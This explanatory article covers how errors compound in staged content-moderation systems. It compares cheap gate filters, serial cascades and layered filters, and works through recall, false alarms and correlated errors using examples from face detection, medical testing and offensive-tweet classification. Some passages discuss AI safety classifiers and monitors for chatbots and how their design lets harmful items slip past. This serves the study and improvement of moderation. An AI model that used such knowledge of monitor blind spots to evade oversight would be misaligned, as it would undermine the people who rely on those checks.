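# Error compounding in staged safety moderation: what a first filter loses and whether later stages can recover it

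## What is a staged safety judgment, and why is the work split up?

Content moderation means checking what people post, send or ask for against a set of rules, and acting on violations. Social networks, marketplaces and the companies behind AI chatbots all do it, at volumes too large for people to read. Many of them split the judgment into steps. A fast automatic filter, the gate, first sorts every item into "pass" or "look further". A slower and more capable model, or a person, then works out what kind of harm the flagged item involves, and the last step is to decide what to do about it. An item that the gate passes normally gets no second look, so a better model at a later stage cannot correct the gate's mistake.

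### One message, three stages

In an invented example, a private message on a social network reads, "I know you get the 6:40 bus. See you there tomorrow." The sender might be a colleague who would like company on the way to work, or a former partner the recipient has asked to stay away.

The gate scores the text from 0 to 1, and the system compares the score with a threshold. In *SafeChat*, a 2026 talk about moderation at the delivery company DoorDash, Pereira gave the threshold as 0.5. Chat messages that score higher go to a large language model, and the rest are delivered. The bus message contains no slur, no weapon and no verb of violence, and a conventional classifier has little else to judge by. It never receives the written policy, as OpenAI pointed out in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), and has to infer the rule from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. If the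 threats among those examples mostly mention an injury, this message will look like a travel arrangement. If it scores 0.4, the system delivers it and the review ends. If it scores 0.6, the system sends it to the next stage, perhaps with its score but without a reason.

At the category stage, a larger model identifies what kind of harm the message might involve. DoorDash's language model gives separate scores for threats, profanity and sexual content instead of a second yes or no. The bus message might get 0.6 for threat, 0.5 for harassment and close to zero for sexual content. In this example, the highest score determines which rulebook applies, so the message goes forward as a possible threat.

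The policy stage applies that rulebook. Meta's public rule on threats, *Violence and Incitement*, covers veiled threats of this kind and requires two signals before Meta removes one. The first is a threat signal, and the policy gives knowledge of a person's daily commute as an example. The second is a contextual signal: the target has reported the message, the target is a child, or someone with local expertise confirms that the message could lead to imminent violence. Meta therefore removes the message if the recipient reports it, but leaves up the same words between two adults if they go unreported. Meta may also disable the account or go to the police where it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm.

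Most of the information that would settle a case (who the sender is, what came before, whether the recipient is frightened) comes in only at the last stage. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar process for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and trained staff then read it together with the surrounding conversations and the user's behaviour over time. The company concedes that a single message can look harmless when the longer pattern does not. Some gates do read the whole exchange, but context costs money to process, and the gate is the part of the system that has to be cheap.

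### Counting the errors

Four rates, defined in a small table with invented numbers, describe how a gate performs. An item is "harmful" if a competent reviewer with the full context would find a violation. This definition sets aside, for now, items on which competent reviewers disagree.

| | Gate flags | Gate passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
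| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all items that are harmful: 10,000 in a million, or 1%. *Recall* is the share of harmful items that the gate flags, here 90%. The *miss rate* is the remaining 10%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that the gate flags, 49,500 out of 990,000, or 5%. Changing the threshold moves recall and the false alarm rate in the same direction. The Merck Manuals' *Understanding Medical Tests and Test Results* explains that in medicine, a cut-off that finds more of the sick also gives more false positives, and moving it the other way produces more false negatives.

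Because harmful items are rare, about 85% of what this gate flags is harmless, even though it wrongly flags only one harmless item in twenty. Meta reported a similar pattern in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), estimating that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram, but that about one removal in ten was a mistake. Only about one in 940 of the items this gate passes is harmful, so a reviewer who read a thousand of them at random would expect to find about one violation, and might conclude that the gate was working nearly perfectly even though it misses a tenth of the harmful items. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because a gate that passed everything would be right 99% of the time, compared with about 95% for this one.

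One per cent is a plausible order of magnitude, though services differ widely. Pereira put the share of DoorDash chat messages that are unsafe at a small single-digit percentage. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a prevalence on Facebook of 0.20 to 0.21% for violent and graphic content in the second quarter of 2026, and 0.07 to 0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity. Each figure covers one policy area, so the total across all rules is higher.

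### Why not run the strong model on everything?

Operators split the work mostly to save money. In the invented example of a million messages, suppose one pass through the gate costs 1 unit and one pass through the strong model costs 100. Running the strong model on every message costs 100 million units, of which 99 million are spent on harmless messages. With the gate in front, the operator pays 1 million units for the gate and 5.85 million for the strong model to check the 58,500 messages the gate flags. The total is 6.85 million, about a fifteenth as much.

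In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimated that monitoring every interaction with a second, comparably capable model could double the cost of serving the first. Their alternative was a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activations the main model has already computed. In their tests, using a probe and passing only uncertain cases to a language model produced fewer errors than using the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the inference cost.

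Speed is another reason to split the work. DoorDash handles more than 4 million chat messages a day and has a fraction of a second to deliver each one, but according to Pereira, an average language-model call takes 2 to 10 seconds. The small classifier in front answers 90% of requests in under 100 milliseconds, and fewer than 10% of messages go on to a later stage.

Staging does not always save money. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that a cascade runs the cheap model on every query, so it can cost more than calling the strong model directly. If the gate costs g per query, the strong model costs s, and the gate forwards a share f of the traffic, staging saves money only when g + fs is less than s. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a system at the AI company Anthropic in which the cost gap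 between the two models was modest. The first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and forwarded about 10% of traffic. For every 3 units that the second classifier would have cost alone, the pair cost 1.3 units, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. The whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than its predecessor, but a newer second-stage classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction, which leaves roughly a factor of two for the staging.

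Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a less obvious benefit of splitting the work. A false alarm from a lone filter results in a refusal, whereas one from a gate only gives the strong model some unnecessary work, which the user need never notice. The operator can therefore set the gate's threshold low, accepting many false alarms in order to miss less.

How low the gate's threshold should be again depends on money. In the invented example, the strong model's work on false alarms costs 4.95 million units, almost three-quarters of the total bill and five times what the gate costs. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of two-tier screening for attacks on websites, gives a general rule. If b is the share of harmless traffic that the slow tier examines, the slow tier becomes the larger expense once one examination costs more than 1/b calls to the fast tier, which is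 20 calls when b is 5% and 1,000 when b is 0.1%. Staging makes high recall at the gate affordable, but the operator always has a financial reason to accept lower recall. An operator who wants to cut the bill will look first at the false alarms, and the easiest way to reduce those is to raise the threshold, which also raises the miss rate.

### Two arrangements under one name

Suppose an operator has to decide how to connect two filters. In a *serial cascade*, the system acts on an item only if both filters flag it, and a pass from either one ends the review. With *layered filters*, either one can block an item, and a harmful item gets through only if both miss it.

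Medical statisticians have long used the same two rules. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls them the AND rule, or "believe the negative", and the OR rule, or "believe the positive". It also explains that when tests are run in sequence, people with the disease who are missed by the first test never get the second. If the first test has poor sensitivity (the medical word for recall), the sequence therefore performs badly however good the second test is. Applied to moderation, this gives the *recall ceiling*: a serial cascade cannot catch a larger share of harmful items than its gate does.

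With the thresholds held fixed, adding a stage to a serial cascade never raises recall, and adding a layered filter never lowers it. The same is true of false alarms, so neither arrangement is simply better. *Evaluation of the performance of rapid diagnostic tests in point-of-care conditions*, a study of Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, among pregnant women in Colombia, combines pairs of the same four rapid tests in both ways. Sensitivity was 92.4 to 98.7% for pairs in parallel and 86.1 to 96.2% for pairs in series. Of the 79 infected women in the sample, pairs in parallel missed between one and six, and pairs in series missed between three and eleven. Specificity, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears, was lower in parallel (97.5 to 99.6%) than in series (99.7 to 100%). The sample is small, and the researchers calculated these combinations from individual test results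 rather than running them as clinical workflows, but the direction of the differences follows from the logic of the two rules. Their size depends on how often the tests fail on the same people.

The terms "multi-stage", "multi-layered" and "defence in depth" are used for both serial cascades and layering, sometimes by the same company. Under the heading of defence in depth, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a serial cascade in which small, fast classifiers pick out content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and a reasoning model then reviews what they picked. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) uses the same phrase for layering, where classifiers block a chatbot's response if the chatbot's own safety training has failed to prevent it. Anthropic moved from layering to a cascade. Its system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had one classifier on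 the user's input and another on the model's output, either of which could block, and its successor put a classifier that uses little compute in front of one that uses more. The classifiers also improved between the two systems, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the new arrangement.

Some systems use a mixed design. The probe that Kramár and colleagues built clears items with low scores, flags items with very high scores directly, and sends only the middle band to the language model. A harmful item can still be caught if it scores in the middle band or above, but one with a low score never reaches the language model and is missed, as in a plain serial cascade.

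### Passed, or filed under the wrong heading

The system can mishandle a harmful item by letting it through, or by flagging it but putting it in the wrong category, so that the wrong policy applies. If the category stage had labelled the bus message as an insult, a service like DoorDash would have blocked it and done nothing more. For a threat, DoorDash also offers the affected person a free cancellation, and in the most severe cases it cancels the order and warns the offender.

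An item that the gate flags but puts in the wrong category still counts as a success in the gate's recall. But the category can determine nearly everything that happens to the item next. Under the policy OpenAI described in August 2025, a plan to hurt someone else went to human reviewers who could refer it to the police, while a plan to hurt oneself led to crisis line information and no police referral. A plan to do both could be handled either way.

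Even when a system detects a violating post, the category assigned to it can change from one stage to the next. Oversight Board's *Weapons Post Linked to Sudan's Conflict* (2024) describes a 2023 case in which a Facebook post gave instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. Meta's classifier caught the post, and the company removed it within seven minutes under its rule on violence and incitement. When the user appealed, a human reviewer put it under restricted goods and services instead. Meta later went back to violence and incitement, but the notice sent to the user had named hate speech. Hardly anyone saw the post, so the public was little affected. The user, however, had to contest a violation that Meta had not found, and the Board (an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions) found that Meta had no way to correct the notice.

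### Where the loss might sit

A later stage may be the weak point, even though the gate has the least information, runs on the cheapest model, and nobody reviews what it passes as safe. The gate sets a ceiling on the system's recall, but the system can fall well short of it. Later stages have to make finer distinctions, and their false alarms affect users, which is a reason to give them a stricter threshold for flagging content.

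In the invented table from earlier, the gate loses 1,000 of 10,000 harmful messages. If the later stages wrongly dismiss 3,000 of the 9,000 they receive, the system catches 60%. A perfect gate would raise that only to about 67%, assuming the later stages still dismissed a third of what reached them, while perfect later stages would raise it to 90%. If the gate lost a third of the harmful messages and the later stages a tenth of the rest, fixing the gate would help more.

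Failures occur at both the first filter and later stages. Pereira retrained DoorDash's small classifier after it let through abusive messages written in abbreviations, which the language model behind it might have understood but never received. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president writing to the Canadian government, described the case of the ChatGPT user who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's automated system detected the user's account in June 2025, human reviewers examined it and the company banned it, but OpenAI did not refer it to the police, as it now would under its revised criteria. OpenAI had a record of that decision to go back to. DoorDash learned about the abbreviations only because the messages led to incidents and its support staff reported them, so any count of known failures probably undercounts those at the first filter.

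## How do errors combine when one judgment follows another?

The standard account of how errors combine along a chain of filters comes from computer vision. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a program that finds faces in photographs. A typical photograph contains about 50,000 rectangular regions, counting every position and size, and at most a few dozen of them hold a face. The program runs 38 classifiers in order, and a region moves on to the next classifier only if the current one accepts it. The first classifier checks two patterns of light and dark, one of which is that eyes are usually darker than cheeks. On a validation set, it could keep every face while rejecting 60% of everything else. The full detector has more than 6,000 such patterns but checks only about 10 of them on an average region.

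In this serial cascade, a face corresponds to a harmful item, and a rejected region to a message that the gate passes as safe.

The longer journal article, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004), gives the arithmetic. Let dᵢ be the share of faces that stage i keeps and fᵢ the share of non-faces it wrongly keeps, each counted "on the examples that get through to it". For a cascade of K stages, the overall recall D and the overall false alarm rate F are then

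D = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_K

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K

With ten stages at 95% recall, the first keeps 95 faces out of 100, the second keeps 95% of those, or about 90, and after the tenth about 60 are left (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With 99% recall at each stage, about 90 are left after the tenth (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). When the losses are small, the total is close to their sum, so ten losses of 1% remove a little under 10% of the faces. Ten losses of 5% remove about 40% rather than 50%, because each later stage loses 5% of a smaller number.

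Multiplication also makes a cascade useful. If each stage wrongly keeps 30% of the non-faces it receives, ten stages together keep about 6 in a million. A classifier with a 30% false alarm rate would be useless alone, but it is easy to make and good enough for each stage of a cascade, as long as it loses almost no faces.

Ordinary training minimises total error, so it gives a missed face and a false positive equal weight. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones gave missed faces more weight. They had to spread the extra weight over every training round, because otherwise the first round absorbed all of it. At a detection rate of 91%, their cascade produced about half as many false positives as one with ordinary training.

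A cascade can be as accurate as a single model even though its errors compound. In face detection, Viola and Jones found that a cascade of ten 20-feature classifiers was about as accurate as a single 200-feature classifier and almost ten times faster. The single classifier also misses faces, so splitting the work into stages adds few errors if the stages mostly miss the same ones. But both detectors used the same kind and total number of features. A moderation gate is usually a much weaker model than the one behind it, so it has more chances to miss something the stronger model would have caught.

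### A thousand harmful messages

A moderation system has far fewer than 38 stages, but even three can lose many harmful messages. In an invented batch of 100,000 messages, 1,000 are harmful. The gate has 95% recall, and the category and policy stages each have 90% recall on the messages that reach them. The false alarm rates of the three stages are 5%, 20% and 20%, in that order.

| Stage | Harmful messages arriving | Harmful messages lost | Harmless messages arriving | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful share of what it flags |
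|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1,000 | 50 | 99,000 | 4,950 | 16% |
| Category | 950 | 95 | 4,950 | 990 | 46% |
| Policy | 855 | about 86 | 990 | 198 | 80% |

The system catches about 770 of the 1,000 harmful messages (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.7695). Of the three stages, the gate loses the fewest messages, just over a fifth of the total lost.

The gate's recall, d₁, still caps the whole system's recall, D, because multiplying d₁ by factors of at most 1 cannot raise it. But every other stage's dᵢ caps D in the same way. Here the category stage limits D to 90%, a tighter limit than the gate's.

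An operator who studied only the messages the gate flagged would overlook the harmful messages it missed and estimate the system's recall at 81%, four percentage points too high.

Viola and Jones found a similar limit when they measured their detector. Loosening the last stage's threshold raised the detection rate only until that stage accepted everything it received, which was equivalent to removing it. To raise the rate further, they had to loosen the stage before it. On a test set with 507 faces, the detection rate rose from 76.1% with 10 false detections to 91.4% with 50, but only to 94.1% with 422.

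### Why each rate belongs to the items that arrive

In the invented batch, 1% of the messages that reach the gate are harmful, compared with 16% at the category stage and 46% at the policy stage. This increase alone would not change a stage's recall or false alarm rate, because recall is measured only on harmful messages and the false alarm rate only on harmless ones. But the gate does not select messages at random within each group, so both rates can still change at later stages.

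The harmless messages that a first filter forwards are the ones that look harmful, such as a joke about murder or a threat that someone quotes to report it, so they are harder to judge than the average harmless message. Viola and Jones likewise found in face detection that deeper stages have higher false positive rates at a given detection rate. The harmful messages that the filter forwards tend to be blatant, which makes them easy for the next stage to catch as well. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine, where the second of two tests that tend to agree has a higher sensitivity among people the first flagged and a lower one among people the first cleared.

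Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 harmful messages are blatant and 400 are veiled, and that each of two filters catches every blatant message and 75% of the veiled ones. Each filter then has a recall of 90% over the whole thousand. The first filter forwards 600 blatant and 300 veiled messages. If the second filter's misses among the veiled messages are independent of the first's, it catches all 600 blatant messages and 225 of the veiled ones, for a total of 825. Multiplying the two filters' overall recalls would give an estimate of 810. The second filter's recall is 91.7% on the messages that reach it, but it would be 75% on the 100 veiled messages that the first filter missed.

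The product rule is exact if each dᵢ is measured on the items that reach stage i, however the stages are related. Multiplying recalls from separate benchmarks can give a wrong result because it assumes the filters err independently. This assumption is common in medicine. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that it simplifies the mathematics and that manufacturers typically do not report how their tests depend on one another.

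Rates can also go out of date. When an operator replaces or retunes the gate, every later stage receives different items, so its old rates no longer apply. Earlier stages can also affect how later ones are trained. When Viola and Jones compared their two training methods, they warned that each early stage had influenced which non-faces the later stages learned from, so corresponding stages in the two cascades had trained on different examples.

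### When two filters miss the same items

Neither filter in the example influences the other, but they agree more often than chance would predict because veiled wording lowers the recall of both. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies involving imperfect diagnostic tests* (2016) shows that when a hidden factor like this has two values, the dependence between two tests varies with the product of their changes in sensitivity between the subgroups. In the example, each filter's recall falls by 25 points on veiled messages. The covariance, which measures how much more often both filters flag a harmful message than independence predicts, is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.015, or 15 in every thousand harmful messages. If the second filter handled veiled and blatant messages equally well, the covariance would be zero, however badly the first filter did on the veiled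 ones.

The general formulas appear in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs and one fecal qPCR*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep. With recalls r₁ and r₂ and covariance c among the true cases,

share that both flag = r₁r₂ + c

share that both miss = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + c

The same c appears in both lines because each filter's total number of misses is fixed. If both filters miss one more item, each must miss one fewer item that the other flags, which leaves one more item that both flag.

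When both recalls are 0.9, c is at most 0.09, a value it reaches when the two filters miss exactly the same tenth of the harmful items. The error correlation ρ is c divided by that maximum, so the share of harmful items that both filters flag is 0.81 + 0.09ρ, and the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Error correlation ρ | Harmful items a serial cascade keeps | Harmful items layered filters miss |
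|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |

Correlation therefore raises the recall of a cascade and lowers that of layered filters. The two effects are equal in percentage points but far apart in proportion. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the cascade's recall from 81% to 81.9%, a small change, but it raises the joint miss rate of the layered filters from 1% to 1.9%, so nearly twice as much harm gets through. Estimating the safety of layered filters by multiplying their miss rates thus relies on the figure most sensitive to the assumption that errors are independent. How strongly the errors of real moderation filters correlate has to be measured.

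When the two recalls differ, ρ cannot reach 1. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the upper limit of the covariance as the smaller of the two recalls minus their product. For recalls of 0.95 and 0.90, this is 0.045. At that limit, a cascade keeps 90% of the harmful items, the same as the weaker filter alone, and layered filters miss 5%, the same as the stronger filter alone.

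Dependence can also be negative. In COVID-19, a PCR test detects the virus, while antibodies can take weeks to develop, by which time the PCR test is likely to be negative again. A rule that required both results to be positive would miss many infections that one test or the other could have found. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the extreme case of two tests that always disagree, for which the AND rule has a sensitivity of zero and the OR rule a sensitivity of one. Two filters with 90% recall cannot always disagree. They differ most when they never miss the same item, in which case a cascade keeps 80% and layered filters miss nothing.

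Training filters differently does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. Viola and Jones trained three face detectors on different initial sets of non-faces, with slightly different weights on the two kinds of error, and kept a detection if at least two of them agreed. With 50 false detections allowed, the vote raised the detection rate from 91.4% for the best single detector to 92.1%. Three independent detectors with detection rates of 91.4% each would have reached about 98%. The vote gained five percentage points when only 10 false detections were allowed, but did slightly worse than the single detector at 167. Viola and Jones attributed the modest improvement to correlated errors.

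### What correlation does to false alarms

The gain in a cascade's recall has a drawback, because a second stage is mainly meant to remove the first one's false alarms, and it removes few of them if the two stages are wrong about the same harmless items. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) report in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* that positive dependence among sick animals reduces the sensitivity of tests in parallel, and positive dependence among healthy animals reduces the specificity of tests in series.

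Suppose an operator runs two filters as a cascade on a million messages, 10,000 of them harmful, and each filter has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. For simplicity, assume that the correlation between the filters' errors, ρ, is the same for harmful and harmless messages. The share of harmless messages that both filters flag is then 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Error correlation ρ | Harmful messages caught | False alarms left | Share of flags that are correct |
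|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,100 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 8,550 | 54,450 | 14% |
| 1 | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8% |

With a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0, the filters catch 450 more harmful messages but raise 44,550 more false alarms. At a correlation of 1, the second filter repeats the first one's verdicts, so the operator pays for it without changing any results.

The two correlations can differ in practice, so Fanshawe and colleagues treat them separately. A cascade works best when its stages agree about harmful items and disagree about harmless ones, and layered filters work best the other way round. A pair of filters that suits one arrangement may therefore be a poor choice for the other. Fanshawe and colleagues also cite early work by Hershey and others on sequences of medical tests, in which adding a test made the whole sequence worse under some combinations of accuracy, dependence and prevalence.

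### Why the best threshold for a stage may be wrong for the system

Viola and Jones built their cascade one stage at a time. For each stage, the designer chose a minimum detection rate and a maximum false positive rate, and the algorithm added features until the stage met both, then started the next. They knew this was a shortcut, and wrote that finding the best combination of stages, features and thresholds was "a tremendously difficult problem".

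Tuning each stage separately can cause unnecessary false alarms, because giving up the same amount of recall reduces false alarms more at some stages than at others. Suppose an operator wants 90% recall from two stages and gives each the same target, about 94.9%. If each stage then flags 10% of the harmless items it receives, the whole system flags 1%. Now suppose the first stage could reach 99% recall by flagging 15% of harmless items, and the second stage, a stronger model, could cut its false alarm rate to 2% by lowering its recall to 91%. Overall recall would still be about 90%, but the system would flag only 0.3% of harmless items. In exchange, the second stage would have to examine 50% more harmless items.

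A different pair of models might reverse the advantage, and the gate's figures alone aren't enough to tell. At the best setting, missing one more harmful item would reduce false alarms and cost by the same amount at every stage. Giving every stage the same target would meet that condition only by chance.

A recall target for the gate also gives every miss equal weight, although the system loses nothing when the gate misses a harmful item that later stages would have dismissed anyway. Zhang and Viola based a method on this observation in *Multiple-Instance Pruning For Learning Efficient Cascade Detectors*. They first train the complete classifier and choose its final threshold. Then they run it on all the training faces, discard those it rejects, and record the remaining faces' scores at each step. They set each early threshold just below the lowest of these scores at that step. Stopping early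 then loses no face in the training data that the complete classifier would have found. This guarantee does not extend to new images, though Zhang and Viola saw no practical loss on a standard test set.

The method also uses the fact that several overlapping regions usually contain the same face, so the detector needs to keep only one. This cut the average number of features per region from about 36 to 16. The nearest equivalent in moderation would be an abusive conversation in which flagging any one of several messages sends the whole conversation to review.

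Moderators would have to use the method with care because it treats the complete classifier's verdicts as the standard. If an operator later replaces the final model with a better one, the gate will keep discarding items the old model would have dismissed, until someone sets a new threshold.

### Carrying the score forward

In an ordinary cascade, an item that barely passes a stage counts the same afterwards as one that passes easily. Bourdev and Brandt (2005), in *Robust Object Detection via Soft Cascade*, replaced the separate stages with a single long classifier. Each feature adds to or subtracts from a running total, and the detector stops when the total falls below the threshold for that point in the sequence.

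Suppose three checks each score an item from 0 to 1, and a hard cascade requires at least 0.5 from each. An item with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.45 fails at the last check despite two strong results. A soft cascade might instead require running totals of at least 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5. The item's totals are 0.9, 1.8 and 2.25, so it passes every check.

Bourdev and Brandt could quickly recalibrate such a detector for a chosen detection rate, false positive rate or speed. They chose how many faces to give up at each point with an adjustable curve, which Zhang and Viola considered arbitrary. On a test set of 3,652 faces, with both methods tuned to the same detection rate in training, Zhang and Viola's thresholds gave the best detection while evaluating about 11 features per region. With the most cautious curve they tried, the detector evaluated about 57 features per region and still performed worse.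 With the most aggressive curve, it evaluated only 8.5, which made it faster than Zhang and Viola's method but less accurate.

A soft cascade can still lose an item for good at the first step, so the ceiling remains. The method also needs scores that can sensibly be added together, which is easy when all the steps come from one training run but much harder when the first step is a keyword filter and the next is a language model.

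### Training the stages together

*Feature-Sharing in Cascade Detection Systems with Multiple Applications* (2017) describes some earlier attempts to choose the settings for all stages together. Luo optimised the thresholds of all stages using the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which seeks the highest recall for a fixed false alarm rate, but did not account for the resources needed to run them. Jun and Jones added an energy limit for two-stage cascades. Raykar and colleagues trained the classifiers together, not just the thresholds, and made this manageable by having each stage output a probability instead of a yes or no.

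A cascade trained on probabilities may still have to make hard decisions when it runs. *Learning Shallow Detection Cascades for Wearable Sensor-Based Mobile Health Applications* (2016) identifies this mismatch as the main disadvantage of the approach, and trains a small number of different models together with an objective closer to the hard decisions of the working system. Joint design can also save computation, as *Cascade Learning by Optimally Partitioning* (2015) finds when it compares choosing all the points that divide a classifier into stages together with choosing them one at a time.

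Every stage of a face detector works from the same image, and later stages only compute more from it, whereas later stages in moderation often receive new information, as with the bus message. Trapeznikov, Saligrama and Castañón (2012), in *Multi-Stage Classifier Design*, studied systems of the second kind, with airport screening and medical diagnosis in mind. Each stage can decide a case either way or send it on for another measurement, at a cost.

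If the probabilities are known, the best rule is for a stage to settle a case only when its chance of being wrong is smaller than the expected loss from passing the case on. That loss includes the resources used by the next measurement and the errors that later stages will make.

The messages most worth escalating are not always the ones the gate is least sure about. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and escalation as a loss of 0.02. On one message, the gate has a 10% chance of being wrong and the next stage a 3% chance, so escalating reduces the expected loss from 0.10 to 0.05. On another, the gate has a 40% chance of being wrong and the next stage a 39% chance, so escalating raises the expected loss from 0.40 to 0.41. A rule based on the gate's uncertainty would escalate the second message before the first, although only the first benefits. In a simulation by Trapeznikov and colleagues,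 where each of two stages received only one of two measurements, a rule based on the first stage's confidence did much worse than their method, which takes the later stage into account.

Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, extended the theory to training any number of classifiers together with the rule that decides when to stop. They argue that training the classifiers separately wastes data, because each one learns from the full range of cases even if it will later receive only a small part of it. The loss they want to minimise is 1 for a wrong final answer plus a penalty for every stage used. Since this loss can't be minimised directly, they constructed a smoother one and proved that minimising it also minimises the original. The proof works backwards from the last stage, so that the decision at each stage accounts for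 expected losses at later stages.

An objective that penalizes all errors equally would be a bad choice for moderation, because harm is so rare that a system that passes everything would score well. An operator would have to penalize misses much more than false alarms. Trapeznikov and colleagues describe this as an easy extension of their method.

Getting the data is a bigger obstacle. Both methods need training examples that include the correct label and the information every stage would have had. An operator who keeps later-stage results only for messages the gate flagged has no such examples for messages the gate passed.

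## How much is lost at the first stage in controlled comparisons?

To measure what a first stage loses, researchers need to know the right answer for the items it passed, so they run staged classifiers on data that people have already labelled in full. Most of these experiments use news stories, web pages or security logs. The closest to moderation is a recent one on offensive tweets.

### Three models in a row

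*Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and Sun, 2026) uses OLID, a public collection of English tweets labelled at three levels. Every tweet is labelled as offensive or not. Offensive tweets are then labelled by whether the offence has a target, and targeted ones by whether the target is an individual, a group or something else. A third of the tweets are offensive, 88% of those have a target, and 62% of the targeted ones are aimed at an individual.

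For each level, they trained a separate copy of BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters. The second model receives only the tweets that the first labels offensive, and the third only those that the second labels targeted. This is a serial cascade, but an unusual one because the first model is as large as the later ones. For comparison, they also trained a joint model in which a single BERT feeds three small output layers.

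They then ran the full cascade on 1,321 validation tweets and counted a tweet as correct only if every level matched its labels. The cascade got 71.7% right. A program that labeled every tweet inoffensive would have scored about 67%, so this score is a poor measure of how much offensive material the system catches.

Ren and colleagues attribute 19.6% of the cascade's errors to the first model and conclude that later stages can't correct them. That would make the first model a fairly minor source of loss, but the figure is hard to reconcile with others in the same paper.

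### Checking the one-fifth figure

A score of 71.7% means about 374 of the 1,321 tweets were wrong. If the first model caused 19.6% of those failures, it misjudged 73 tweets, or 5.5% of the total. A model that made only 73 errors would have a macro-F1 of about 0.94, but the first model averaged only 0.774 on the validation tweets. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive tweets. The best system in the 2019 competition on this dataset scored 0.83 on the official test set.

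The calculation can also run backwards, from the score to the number of errors. The overall proportions imply about 440 offensive and 881 inoffensive tweets in the validation set. If the first model misses m offensive tweets and raises a false alarms, then

F1 for offensive tweets = 2(440 − m) / [2(440 − m) + m + a]

F1 for inoffensive tweets = 2(881 − a) / [2(881 − a) + m + a]

and the average of the two has to be 0.774. The fewest errors that give this average are 223, all of them misses. The most are 295, all of them false alarms.

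| | First-stage errors | Share of all 1,321 tweets | Share of the 374 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the paper states | 73 | 5.5% | 19.6% |
| If all errors are misses | 223 | 17% | 60% |
| If all errors are false alarms | 295 | 22% | 79% |

Every first-stage error is also an end-to-end failure, because the first label is already wrong. The first stage therefore accounts for well over half of the failures.

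A second check, which doesn't use F1, supports the same conclusion. A later model can only cause a failure on an offensive tweet that the first model flagged. If the first model caused just 73 failures, the later models must have caused the other 301 on at most 440 offensive tweets, so they got more than two-thirds of those tweets wrong. Labelling all of them "targeted at an individual" would get only about 45% wrong.

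The 19.6% may instead be a share of all 1,321 tweets. That would be 259 errors, which fits the range in the table. Given a macro-F1 of 0.774, about 150 of them would be misses and 109 false alarms, so the gate would have lost about a third of the offensive tweets. Or the figure may count only one kind of error. If that is missed offensive tweets, the first model must also have raised about 210 false alarms, although most of its errors on the official test set were misses. Both readings are guesses, so the published 19.6% is best left out of any estimate of what gates lose.

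### Blocking

*HCRE* (2026), a paper on identifying how people or things named in different documents are related, defines an "error propagation ratio" as the share of all misclassifications caused by wrong predictions at earlier levels. By that definition, the ratio for the tweet cascade is at least 60%.

A measure that divides by the number of harmful items is more useful to moderators, and research on sorting documents into trees of categories has had an equivalent for two decades. Lim, Sun and Ng (2003), in *Performance measurement framework for hierarchical text classification*, studied "blocking", where a classifier high in the tree wrongly rejects a document and the classifiers below never receive it. A classifier's blocking factor is the share it rejects of the documents that belong under it. The blocking factor of the classifier at the root of the tree is equivalent to the gate's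 miss rate.

The experiment used Reuters news stories arranged in three small trees. The root classifier decides whether a story belongs in the tree, and later classifiers decide, for example, whether it is about grain and then whether it is about wheat. Each tree had two versions, one using naive Bayes, a simple method based on word probabilities, and one using support vector machines (SVMs), which are usually more accurate on text. The table counts labels because a story can have several. Its last two columns come from adding up the published results for each category.

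| Tree (number of correct labels) | Method | Root's miss rate | Labels missed in total | Missed at the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain and crude oil (584) | Naive Bayes | 10.1% | 124 | 59 |
| | SVM | 4.3% | 53 | 25 |
| Livestock and vegetable oil (142) | Naive Bayes | 4.9% | 44 | 7 |
| | SVM | 4.2% | 34 | 6 |
| Metals, cocoa, rice and others (130) | Naive Bayes | 15.4% | 64 | 20 |
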